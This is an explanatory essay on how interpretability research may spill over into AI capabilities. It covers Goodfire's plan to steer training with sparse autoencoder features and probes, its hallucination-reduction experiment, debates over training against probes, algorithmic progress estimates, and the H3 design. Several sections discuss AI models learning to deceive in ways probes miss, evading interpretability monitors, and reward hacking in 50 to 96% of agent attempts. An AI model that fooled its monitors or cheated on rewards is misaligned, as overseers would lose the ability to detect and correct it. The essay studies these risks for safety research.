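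Such limits exist for some narrow tasks. A transformer that sorts 1,000 numbers by looking back over the whole list before writing each number makes about a million comparisons, while a standard sorting program needs about 10,000. But computer scientists could have pointed out this gap without looking inside a network. It also matters less in practice, because AI chips make many comparisons at once.

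Other evidence is indirect. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model reads in training, so better ways of learning must be possible, although evolution gave children a head start. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, which shows that earlier designs had room for improvement. But they made much of that improvement by trial and error, which suggests they can improve designs a lot without interpretability.

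A direct comparison would strongly support Bushnaq. Researchers would study a component of a strong model, design a replacement based on what they learned, and get better results with the same training compute. One success could be luck, but repeated gains that ordinary experiments had missed would be hard to dismiss. The gains would also have to last as models grow. People who accept the "bitter lesson", the view that general methods with more computing power eventually beat human insight, would expect them to fade. H3 is the kind of case to examine, since its designers drew on research into induction heads.

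### Whether a designed system would be safer

Someone could accept this argument and still welcome the result. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* thought that capability advances based on interpretability ought to be interpretable themselves, and Olah's 2019 bet relied on a similar hope. Another commenter wanted a "negative alignment tax", where aligned systems would improve faster than unaligned ones, giving developers a selfish reason to choose the safer approach. The commenter added that people who set out to work on alignment might then end up leading in capabilities, with all the responsibilities that involves.

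This reply is strongest for a system that passes Bushnaq's test. A language model written by hand would be extremely long, but reviewers could search it, test its parts separately and delete what they didn't want. Readable code can still be dangerous, as computer viruses are, but a reviewer can find out what it does.

But developers can benefit long before they get that far. An engineer who learns why one component works can improve it and train the rest of the network as usual. The new model may be stronger, but its billions of learned numbers are no easier to read. H3 is an example, because its designers still relied on ordinary training. Understanding a small part of a network can therefore be enough to improve capabilities before people have designed most of the system, which the promised safety gain requires. This is a good reason to take Soares's prediction about timing seriously, even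 for someone who doubts that anyone will ever write GPT-2 by hand.

Companies will have a reason to avoid readable networks if they perform worse. Stephen Casper, another researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, observed in 2023 that in most existing examples the more interpretable models were less capable. But in Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, changes meant to help the network learn also made its neurons readable. If the same holds for language models, stronger designs could become easier to inspect without any extra effort. Cammarata's figures for Qwen3-32B are consistent with that, but his better tools might account for much of the improvement since 2023.

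## Using interpretability tools to shape training

Engineers can also use interpretability to influence what a network learns without changing its design. Goodfire calls this intentional design, and its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, explained the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, hoping their tests catch every problem. McGrath wants them to see, during training, what the model would learn from each example and choose which lessons to keep. He expects most of the early benefit in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because the model has formed most of its concepts by then.

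### Keeping the arithmetic and dropping the pirate

McGrath gives the example of a text that works through simple arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic, but it also starts talking like a pirate all the time. Ordinary training offers no way to teach the model the arithmetic without the pirate voice.

Goodfire begins by splitting the training update into the features of a sparse autoencoder. Training computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change if each number in its internal activity rose slightly. For each feature *i*, Goodfire calculates a score:

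*sᵢ* = (1/*T*) Σₜ *aᵢ*(*t*) × (*dᵢ* · *g*(*t*))

*T* is the number of tokens in the text, *aᵢ*(*t*) is how active the feature is at token *t*, *dᵢ* is the pattern of activity that represents the feature, and *g*(*t*) is the gradient at that token. The dot stands for an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results.

Suppose the internal activity were just two numbers and the gradient at one word was (−0.5, −0.2). A pirate feature with the pattern (1, 0) and an activity of 2 would score 2 × −0.5 = −1. An arithmetic feature with the pattern (0, 1) and an activity of 3 would score 3 × −0.2 = −0.6. A negative score means turning the feature up would reduce the error, so training will tend to strengthen both features. Averaging a feature's scores over all the words gives its score for the whole text.

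Automatically written labels then describe what each feature represents. In McGrath's example, the text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic. However, a feature that is inactive throughout the text always scores zero, even if training is about to make the model use it. McGrath calls the method "somewhat hacky" and thinks intentional design will need much better ways to interpret gradients. OpenAI has used a related calculation to find the features behind misbehaviour in a model it had already trained on inaccurate health information, but not to decide what a model learns.

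A researcher could then delete the pirate part of the gradient by replacing *g* with *g* − (*d* · *g*)*d*, where *d* has length 1. In the example above, this changes (−0.5, −0.2) to (0, −0.2). McGrath says this eventually fails. The text still contains pirate words, so the model keeps making errors until it predicts them, and training strengthens any other way of predicting them. The model might combine other features or predict the words using a later layer.

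Goodfire's principle is therefore "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients). Preventative steering, one of the methods McGrath cites as an inspiration, illustrates this. The researcher adds the pirate pattern to the model's activity during training, so the model already predicts pirate words and training puts little pressure on it to learn the habit itself. After training, the researcher stops adding the pattern.

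Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, explains when an intervention is likely to work. If a model can do well on the training data only by getting around the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the data also fits a more acceptable lesson, the intervention only has to make the bad lesson harder to learn than the good one. The pirate text is an example of the first case, because a model can't predict pirate words without learning how pirates talk. Inaccurate health advice is an example of the second, because it fits both a narrow lesson (give bad health advice) and a broad one (be harmful in general). A fairly weak intervention might therefore be enough to block the broad lesson.

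McGrath's essay gives no results from a model trained to do the arithmetic without the pirate voice. He also admits that a developer could solve this problem by ordinary means, such as generating the same solutions in plain English. He likes the prospect of choosing what the model learns from every example during training, without collecting more data.

### A probe as the source of reward

Goodfire's first published experiment in intentional design used probes, a simpler tool. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used them to reduce hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with about 12 billion adjustable numbers.

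The researchers started with about 20,000 questions that call for long, factual answers on subjects such as law, medicine and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out nearly five million claims in Gemma's answers, checked them by searching the web, and found about 23% unsupported. The researchers used these labels to train one probe that locates claims and another that estimates whether a claim is false. They also had Gemma try to correct or retract its false claims, had Gemini grade the attempts, and trained two more probes to predict the grades, one for corrections and one for retractions.

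In the reinforcement learning that followed, Gemma answered questions and the first two probes flagged doubtful claims. Gemma then wrote several responses to each flagged claim, each keeping, retracting or correcting it. One of the grading probes scored each correction or retraction, while the original Gemma scored how readable and to the point it was. The reward was the product of these scores, and training made high-scoring responses more likely.

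The grading probes measured activity inside a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new responses, not inside the model being trained. The trained model could therefore earn a higher reward only by writing something different, not by rearranging its internal activity. It could still have learned to write text that produced misleading probe scores.

On 999 test questions, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it picked the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the experiment,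 reports that inserting corrections reduced hallucinations by 24.9% even with the untrained model. So the training changed Gemma modestly, and much of the 58% reduction depends on a monitor that runs alongside it.

After training, Gemma made an average of 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not simply become vaguer. Gemini picked the trained model's answer in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Gemma's general ability also barely changed. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less.

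Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the probes still worked on the trained model. The grading probes picked out good corrections and retractions about as well as they did on the frozen copy, though this comparison used only one training run. The flagging probes also worked. With corrections inserted, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% of the false claims.

This is good evidence that the model didn't quickly learn to evade the probes, but the training lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers acknowledge that longer training might change the result. They also used Gemini to label the training data and to measure the outcome. They checked many of the labels by hand, but a consistent error by Gemini could still have affected both.

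### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Developers can also use interpretability to choose data before training begins. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a later Goodfire paper, studies preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers used features to predict how a set of these pairs would change Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, then trained the model to check the predictions. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (*R*² = 0.9). This is some of the best evidence so far that the forecasting Lindsey's team at Anthropic wants is possible.

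The pairs came from Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its training data along with its Olmo models. Preference training had made Olmo more capable, but also more willing to fulfil harmful requests presented as fiction or hypothetical scenarios. Goodfire traced part of this to pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged the model to comply and the rejected answer discouraged it. It then tested changes meant to fix the problem without losing the gains in ability. The method also revealed a change nobody had thought to test for, which was that Olmo had become more willing to write stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

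Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), at Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, have independently developed a lighter method for checking training data that looks harmless. Before training a model on a dataset, they average the model's internal activity over that dataset and add the average to the model's activity. If the model then shows a bias or behaves unsafely, the dataset may teach it the same behaviour.

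Checking data like this optimizes against the tool much less than using it as a reward does, because a person makes only a handful of choices, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the model at every step to raise its score. A developer who keeps editing a dataset until the forecast looks good could still end up with data that teaches the model something harmful that the tool cannot detect.

### Better control and cheaper learning

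The pirate example shows why the same method counts as both alignment and capabilities research. A developer could control the model's character by removing the pirate lesson. The same calculation and training method could also remove the stray lessons about "So" and encouraging language, which may help the model learn more arithmetic from the same text.

McGrath says that using interpretability tools in training would make learning more efficient and improve alignment. A preference label records only which of two answers was better, while a person who writes "stop talking like a pirate" says what was wrong. Feature labels could link that comment to the right part of the update, so the model might learn from one comment what would otherwise take many examples. For alignment, McGrath imagines replacing the user with a language model that follows a written constitution and decides what the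 model being trained may learn from each example.

The hallucination experiment seems to pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's test for differential progress, because false claims fell while general ability stayed about the same. Some of the gain also concerns honesty, since Gemma's internal activity evidently contained information that its stated ratings left out. When the researchers used the probes to choose among 256 responses, the results were nearly 15 percentage points better than when they used Gemma's own ratings.

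The price of the reward matters more for capabilities. Reinforcement learning has worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers cheaply. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the judge for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800. The $3,800 covers only the rewards, not the earlier work of having Gemini check millions of claims to produce the probes' training data, so the saving grows as the probes are reused. If probes can make other qualities this cheap to judge, developers can train for those too. Prasad and colleagues suggest reducing sycophancy, which would help safety, and making code less wordy, which is mainly a commercial improvement.

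McGrath expects "a dramatically better return to scale" from intentional design, which would include a model learning more from each example. This experiment measured the cost of a reward, so the claim about learning still needs a direct test.

### Whether training ruins the test

Many critics of intentional design worry less about faster AI progress than about interpretability tools becoming unreliable. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception. The model can avoid the penalty by deceiving less or by deceiving in a way that the probe misses, and training reinforces either one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called training on such tools "the most forbidden technique". Steven Byrnes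 quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with them about the straightforward way of doing this with language models.

A rough calculation shows how well training against an interpretability tool has to work to be as safe as using the tool only as a test. In a hypothetical case, 60 of every 100 models a company might train are honest, 30 are deceptive in a way the tool can detect, and 10 are deceptive in a way it cannot. If the company only tests its models and discards every one that fails, 10 of the remaining 70 are deceptive, or about 14%. If it trains against the tool instead, those 30 models become either honest or better at hiding their deception. The deceptive share then stays within 14% only if no more than four of them learn to hide it. Training looks better if the company would be tempted to release a model that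 had failed the test, since discarding a model wastes the money spent training it.

Byrnes thinks a different kind of AI might avoid this problem. People can feel distress because they believe a faraway friend is suffering, and he thinks this means the brain's reward system reads beliefs without directly rewriting them. An AI that stored beliefs and desires separately might work the same way, but language models have no such division. He later added that such an AI could still happen to deceive in a way that its alarm missed, be rewarded for it and learn to repeat it. Goodfire's frozen copy has the same weakness, because it stops training from directly altering the activity that the probe reads but not from reinforcing text that happens to fool the probe.

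McGrath accepts that simply training against a probe teaches a model to fool the probe, and he calls the loss of an independent check "a real tension". He suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools run on every example, so they must need little compute, and sparse autoencoders would suit this. Testing happens once before release, so a developer could use slower tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. McGrath concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the two sets can be. He says solutions like this are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model.

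Nanda lists several questions that such testing would have to answer. One is whether training against a probe also breaks different tools, such as activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's internal activity. Another is whether a new probe trained on the finished model would work normally. He is more worried about methods that retrain the probe every hundred steps or so, because a model that repeatedly learns to evade new probes may become hard to probe at all.

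### Habryka and Nanda on Goodfire's plan

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the plan would make interpretability harder overall. He described Goodfire as a lab whose whole selling point was measuring misalignment with interpretability and then training against the measurement. He also defended the guess-and-check process that McGrath wants to replace. Developers currently leave a model's internals out of training, which gives them some assurance that nobody has optimised those internals to look good.

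Nanda, who has worked on such methods himself, read the essay as proposing research, not as describing the centre of Goodfire's business, and McGrath confirmed this. Habryka still could not see how Goodfire would justify its $1.25 billion valuation (reported in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*) without helping to train leading models. McGrath thought the leading companies were unlikely customers, since they could copy a good technique themselves. Habryka replied that they were more likely to buy Goodfire outright, and nine months later The Information reported that OpenAI had discussed doing so.

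Nanda argued that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he saw no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internal activity. Some goals may even be easier to specify internally, such as that a model should not behave well only because it knows someone is watching. A commenter answered that the order of the checks matters. Developers who train on behaviour can still look for problems in the model's written reasoning and then in its internal activity. If they train on the internal activity and it stops showing signs of problems, they have nothing further to check. Nanda replied that interpretability includes many tools, and that one might still work when another fails.

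Nanda was also reassured that these methods would be hard to fit into the training systems of leading laboratories. But a reply to his post pointed out that a developer could run a probe on the model's activity and add the result to the reward, as Habryka had also suggested. Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying", and another participant estimated that it would take a few days. This kind of method, which Goodfire has already tested, is therefore the easiest to add. The commenter who wanted a held-out check expected laboratories to adopt any useful technique unless someone had shown that it taught models to hide things. Nanda thought other researchers could easily test for this and considered it a high priority.

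He also guessed that using these methods only for capabilities would damage audits much less than using them for safety. Training a model to write tidier code doesn't reward it for disguising deception, but penalising signs of deception might. If he is right, projects meant to improve safety could do the most harm to interpretability as a safety check.

Nanda counts preventing reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, as both safety and capabilities work. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found it in 50 to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on common tests for AI agents. Goodfire built probes that caught cases that monitoring the models' written reasoning had missed. It suggests using the probes to pause training and repair the tasks that encourage cheating, which would not require rewarding a model for not triggering the probes. But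 Goodfire is also studying how to stop models from learning to cheat, and Nanda has warned that training for this might damage the ability to detect deception in general.

In February, Nanda could still say that interpretability had not proved useful as a final test, so developers might not lose much if training made its tools unreliable. They have more to lose now that Anthropic runs internal monitors. If models' written reasoning becomes less revealing, as Lindsey fears, developers whose training had made those monitors unreliable would have few other ways to catch a deceptive model.

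## Whether scale makes insight from interpretability unimportant

Interpretability can speed up AI through better designs or training only if human insight adds something that more computing power would not supply anyway. Many AI researchers doubt that it does. They often cite an essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who argued that human insight has a poor record in AI. If he is right and his argument applies to interpretability, much of the worry that interpretability research will speed up capabilities is misplaced.

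### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. During a single project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of it, so adding their own knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system. A few years later they have vastly more, and methods that can use it perform better.

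Most computer-chess researchers had worked on programs that drew on human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of possible moves. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, systems based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did far more computation. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-made rules for finding edges and simple shapes. In each case, Sutton writes, built-in knowledge helped at first and later held the field back. He wants researchers to build in only methods that let machines make discoveries themselves, above all search and learning.

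Sutton's vision example contains an exception, since modern image networks still use convolution, a structure designed by people in which the same small detector scans the whole picture. He was also criticizing the use of people's ideas about chess or speech, whereas interpretability researchers study what a network has learned. But Sutton also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If that applies to artificial networks, it counts against interpretability as a safety tool too. It probably counts less against safety uses, since the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a serious problem using a few directions in the model's activity, without a general account of how the model works.

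### Chan's exceptions

Lawrence Chan cited the bitter lesson when discussing H3, a language-model design inspired by research on induction heads. He wrote that earlier papers had also credited interpretability for capability gains, but as far as he knew, none of that work had contributed to the strongest models or kept its advantage as models grew. He thought the lesson applied to almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks.

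Another participant asked which attempts besides attention had survived. Chan named residual connections, better positional encodings and layer normalisation. Nearly every large language model now uses some version of each, so their origins are a small test of whether looking inside networks leads to lasting ideas.

Residual connections carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. Researchers at Microsoft introduced them in 2015 after finding that very deep image networks made more errors than shallower ones, even on their training data. Extra layers shouldn't increase that error, because they could pass their input along unchanged, so the researchers made that the default. They had identified the problem from the training error, which can be measured without looking inside the network.

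Layer normalisation keeps the activity in each layer within a steady range. It grew out of batch normalisation, whose inventors had a theory about the inside of the network. They thought training was slow because each layer's inputs kept shifting as earlier layers changed. Later experiments found that this shifting had little to do with why the technique worked.

Positional encodings, which tell a transformer the order of the words, are the best case for interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) says researchers found the limits of the original scheme by carefully studying the transformer and what it had learned. The schemes that replaced it helped models handle much longer texts, which scaling up the old one would not have done. Potts counts this as interpretability "in a broad sense". That qualification is needed because the inventors of rotary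 encoding, now a common choice, derived it mathematically from the requirement that attention depend on the distance between words. None of Chan's exceptions seems to have needed the detailed reverse-engineering that worries Bushnaq and Soares.

Chan wrote that because so few ideas last, each failure is weak evidence, and one success could have a very large effect. He therefore did not conclude that researchers can safely publish everything. If companies had tried 20 ideas from interpretability on large models and all had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Nobody outside the companies knows how many they have tried.

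People who cite the bitter lesson to argue against spillover from interpretability to capabilities may mean that computing power matters more than ideas, that ideas matter but come from trial and error, or that ideas from interpretability in particular stop helping as models grow. Someone can reject any one of these claims and still hold the other two.

### Computing power against ideas

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period. For language models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates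 that algorithms improve about threefold a year, while the computation a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold. By these estimates, the falling cost of computation, which Sutton's explanation relies on, is slower than algorithmic progress. Training runs have grown much faster than the cost of computation has fallen, mainly because companies spend more on them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put algorithmic gains higher, at about sixfold a year. Individual benchmarks are a poor basis for such an estimate, because models soon get nearly everything right. The researchers, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting this equation to 1,324 scores:

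*score*(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*))

*C_m* is the capability of model *m*, *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α_b* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit uses no information about release dates or training compute, so researchers can compare its results with both without circular reasoning. It assumes that a single number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is not really true, though the rankings mostly match people's experience of the models.

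The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms, this equals about 25 times more compute each year, with algorithms accounting for 56% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. With the older estimate of a threefold gain from algorithms, their share is 44%. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% or 80% for their current share.

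Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Growth of 4.1-fold a year would have increased training compute roughly a hundredfold in that time.

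Kaplan's statement may not apply to the whole industry. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that "most" does not rule out the strongest Claude models having used more compute.

Kaplan's data also show that models can become much more capable without starting from a better text predictor. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, well above GPT-4.5's 137, although GPT-4.5 was the better predictor. These gains came largely from reinforcement learning,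 a general method that improves with more computation and that Sutton has spent his career developing. This is evidence against the claim that computing power matters more than ideas, but it doesn't contradict Sutton's essay, which is about what kinds of ideas succeed.

Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may also come from scale, because an innovation can save a larger share of computation in a large model than in a small one. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. The design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a company discovers it at the smaller size and measures its benefit at the larger one, most of the apparent gain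 comes from growth in compute. Davidson thinks this distorts companies' own estimates only slightly, because they probably compare new methods with ones that are a few months old.

### How researchers found the ideas that worked

An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations produced this gain. They removed innovations from a small modern transformer, separately and together, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same error. They expressed the saving as a function, *f*(*C*), where the new method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) computation to match the old method using *C*. Whether an idea scales then depends on whether *f* rises, stays level or falls towards 1 as *C* grows.

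Most of the changes brought small gains that stayed about the same as models grew. The main exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads a text one word at a time, to the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM kept growing with scale. In small models, all the changes together made training 7.9 times more efficient than it was with the LSTM, though multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between network size and the amount of training data. The table gives their estimates and the origin of each change.

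| Change | Saving in computation | How researchers arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer in place of LSTM | 352× at 2023 scale | A Google team wanted a translation model that could process all the words of a sentence at once |
| More data relative to network size ("Chinchilla" scaling) | 3.7× at 2023 scale | DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and compared their errors |
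| Mixture of experts | About 2× | Researchers wanted larger networks without more computation for each word |
| Adam, a training method | Under 2× | Its inventors combined the strengths of two earlier methods |
| Newer normalisation | Under 2× | Researchers simplified layer normalisation, moved it and tested the results |
| Rotary positional encoding | Under 2× | Its inventors derived it mathematically |
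| SwiGLU, a change to how neurons respond | Under 2× | Noam Shazeer tried several variants |

Shazeer offered no explanation for SwiGLU's success and credited it to divine benevolence. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments were more careful than those in a 2020 paper led by Kaplan and corrected an error in it. The earlier paper had advised developers to put too much of their extra computation into larger networks and too little into data. Nothing in the table depended on explaining what a trained language model was doing inside. But the inventors of the transformer and rotary encoding reasoned about what a design should do before they tested it, so trial and error isn't quite the right description of their work.

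The largest figures in the table are the least certain. The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold gain comes from extending a curve far beyond the data. The study also covers little of the progress in data and none of the recent progress in reinforcement learning.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effect of data directly by training small models with different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while the newer recipes made it only 3.7 times more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues had put the gain from data at no more than threefold, based on earlier estimates that they considered highly uncertain. The gap may be partly because Patel and Han measured performance on fairly easy questions.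 They also warn that careful data selection helps small models most, because large models have more capacity to learn from mediocre text.

Developers find better data mostly by experiment. They filter a collection of text in a new way, train a model on the result and see whether the model performs better. If data matters this much, interpretability may be more likely to raise capabilities by predicting what a dataset will teach, as Goodfire did for preference training, than by suggesting a new model design.

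Patel and Han think their 3.7-fold figure undervalues work on the model. Much of that work kept training from breaking down as networks grew, which let developers use more computation. Layer normalisation and residual connections matter partly for this reason. Some human insights have therefore lasted because they helped developers scale up, although the bitter lesson is that insight and scale compete. An interpretability finding that explained why large training runs fail could be valuable in the same way, even if it saved no computation in a small model.

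Interpretability can also contribute when progress depends on trial and error, by helping researchers choose what to try. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

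If interpretability made researchers 10% more productive, progress in this model would be about 5% faster. If it also made their experiments 10% more informative, progress would be 10% faster. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's spending on compute, which also covers serving customers, has grown about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company that spends this much has good reason to want a tool that rules out bad experiments before they are run.

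### Whether interpretability can itself use more computation

Potts argues that an interpretability researcher can point out where a model is failing and leave the remedy to a general method, as happened with positional encodings. Critics who think ideas from interpretability matter less as models scale usually assume instead that people would find something inside a network and build it into the next one by hand.

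Goodfire makes a stronger claim for intentional design, its plan to choose what a model learns from each example. McGrath believes the plan is on "the right side of the Bitter Lesson" because it puts more computation into backpropagation, the most general part of training. The training would improve as the AI models supervising each update improved, without anyone needing new insights about language or arithmetic. He says people often assume instead that the company wants to write networks by hand or fill them with human rules of thumb.

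This is a fair reading of Sutton, who objected to building in people's discoveries, not to complicated training. But the plan still depends on some human assumptions, and more computation would not correct them if they were wrong. For example, sparse autoencoders treat each concept as a direction in a model's activity, but McGrath acknowledges that networks also represent things in more complex shapes that researchers don't yet know how to use.

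Deciding what a model should ignore carries a similar risk. In McGrath's pirate example, the feature for phrases beginning with "So" may have little to do with arithmetic, as he says, but people often say "so" just before drawing a conclusion, and a model that learned to do the same might reason better. Ordinary training would keep the habit if it helped, but a person or a supervising model might discard it. In Sutton's account, this is how built-in knowledge holds a system back.

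Removing the pirate voice, by contrast, reflects a preference about how the model should behave, and developers can't use more computation to find out which voice customers want or whether the model should be honest. The bitter lesson therefore gives more reason to doubt that intentional design will keep raising capabilities than to doubt that it will keep helping developers control what models learn. It gives even less reason to doubt the value of an audit, because an audit only has to reveal what a model is doing and doesn't have to outperform a larger model.

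Researchers could test McGrath's claim by training models of several sizes with and without intentional design, giving both versions the same total computation. That total would have to include the interpretability tools. If the tools added 20% to the computation in each training step, the model would have to learn more than 20% faster per step for the method to help. Researchers could then plot *f*(*C*) for the method. A curve falling towards 1 would support Chan, a flat curve would mean a lasting gain, and a rising curve would mean the gain grows with scale, as the transformer's did. Goodfire's hallucination experiment used only one size of model, so it can't show how the gain changes with scale.

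## What interpretability has contributed to capabilities so far

People who worry that interpretability research speeds up AI usually cite H3 and Hyena, two designs meant to replace attention in language models. Both drew on Anthropic's research on induction heads. Alarm about H3 among people in AI safety helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan to ask whether the field should publish its findings. Neither design replaced the transformer, but their descendants have done better than most people in that discussion expected.

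### What induction heads do

Attention works through many small units called heads, each of which searches the earlier words for something different and copies information from them. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described heads that continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text.

Suppose a story introduces Captain Abara, and the word "Captain" comes up again 300 words later. Two heads in different layers let the model predict the next word. The first head adds to each word a record of the word before it, so "Abara" carries a record of "Captain". When the model reaches the second "Captain", the other head, called an induction head, finds the word with that record, "Abara", and raises its probability. This works even for a name that never appeared in training, because the heads only need to match and copy.

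Olsson's group argued that heads like these account for most of a transformer's in-context learning, its ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it without further training. The evidence was strongest in small models. The finding gave researchers trying to replace attention an idea of what a replacement would have to do.

### H3

Engineers wanted a replacement because attention is expensive on long texts. It compares each word with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, *N*². State space models avoid this by carrying a summary of fixed size through the text and updating it at each step:

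*xᵢ* = *A xᵢ*₋₁ + *B uᵢ*

Here *uᵢ* is the current input, *xᵢ* is the summary, and *A* and *B* are learned tables of numbers. During training, a standard shortcut called the fast Fourier transform lets these models process a whole text in time proportional to *N* log *N*. If a text grows from 2,048 tokens to 65,536, the computation needed for attention rises 1,024-fold, while *N* log *N* rises about 47-fold.

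But state space models were clearly worse at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues gave small networks two toy tests in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). In the first, a special symbol appears in a string of 30 symbols and then again at the end, and the network has to recall what followed it the first time. In the second, associative recall, the network sees a list of pairs and has to recall the partner of a repeated symbol. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2. Attention solved both tests and the existing state space models solved neither. The researchers concluded that these models could not reliably remember what came after a particular event or compare symbols that were far apart.

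They designed H3 to do both:

*output* = *Q* × SSM₂(SSM₁(*K*) × *V*)

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three learned versions of the input, and SSM₁ and SSM₂ are state space models. SSM₁ stores the last few symbols, so it still holds the "a" when the network reaches the "2" after it. The inner multiplication passes the "2" to SSM₂ because it followed an "a". SSM₂ stores the "2" for the rest of the text, and the outer multiplication outputs it when "a" appears again. The layer does what an induction head does without comparing every pair of symbols.

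The table gives the results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The toy scores come from two-layer networks, and the perplexities come from 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters.

| Design | Growth of cost with text length | First toy test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | *N*² | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
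| S4D, an earlier state space model | *N* log *N* | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another | *N* log *N* | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
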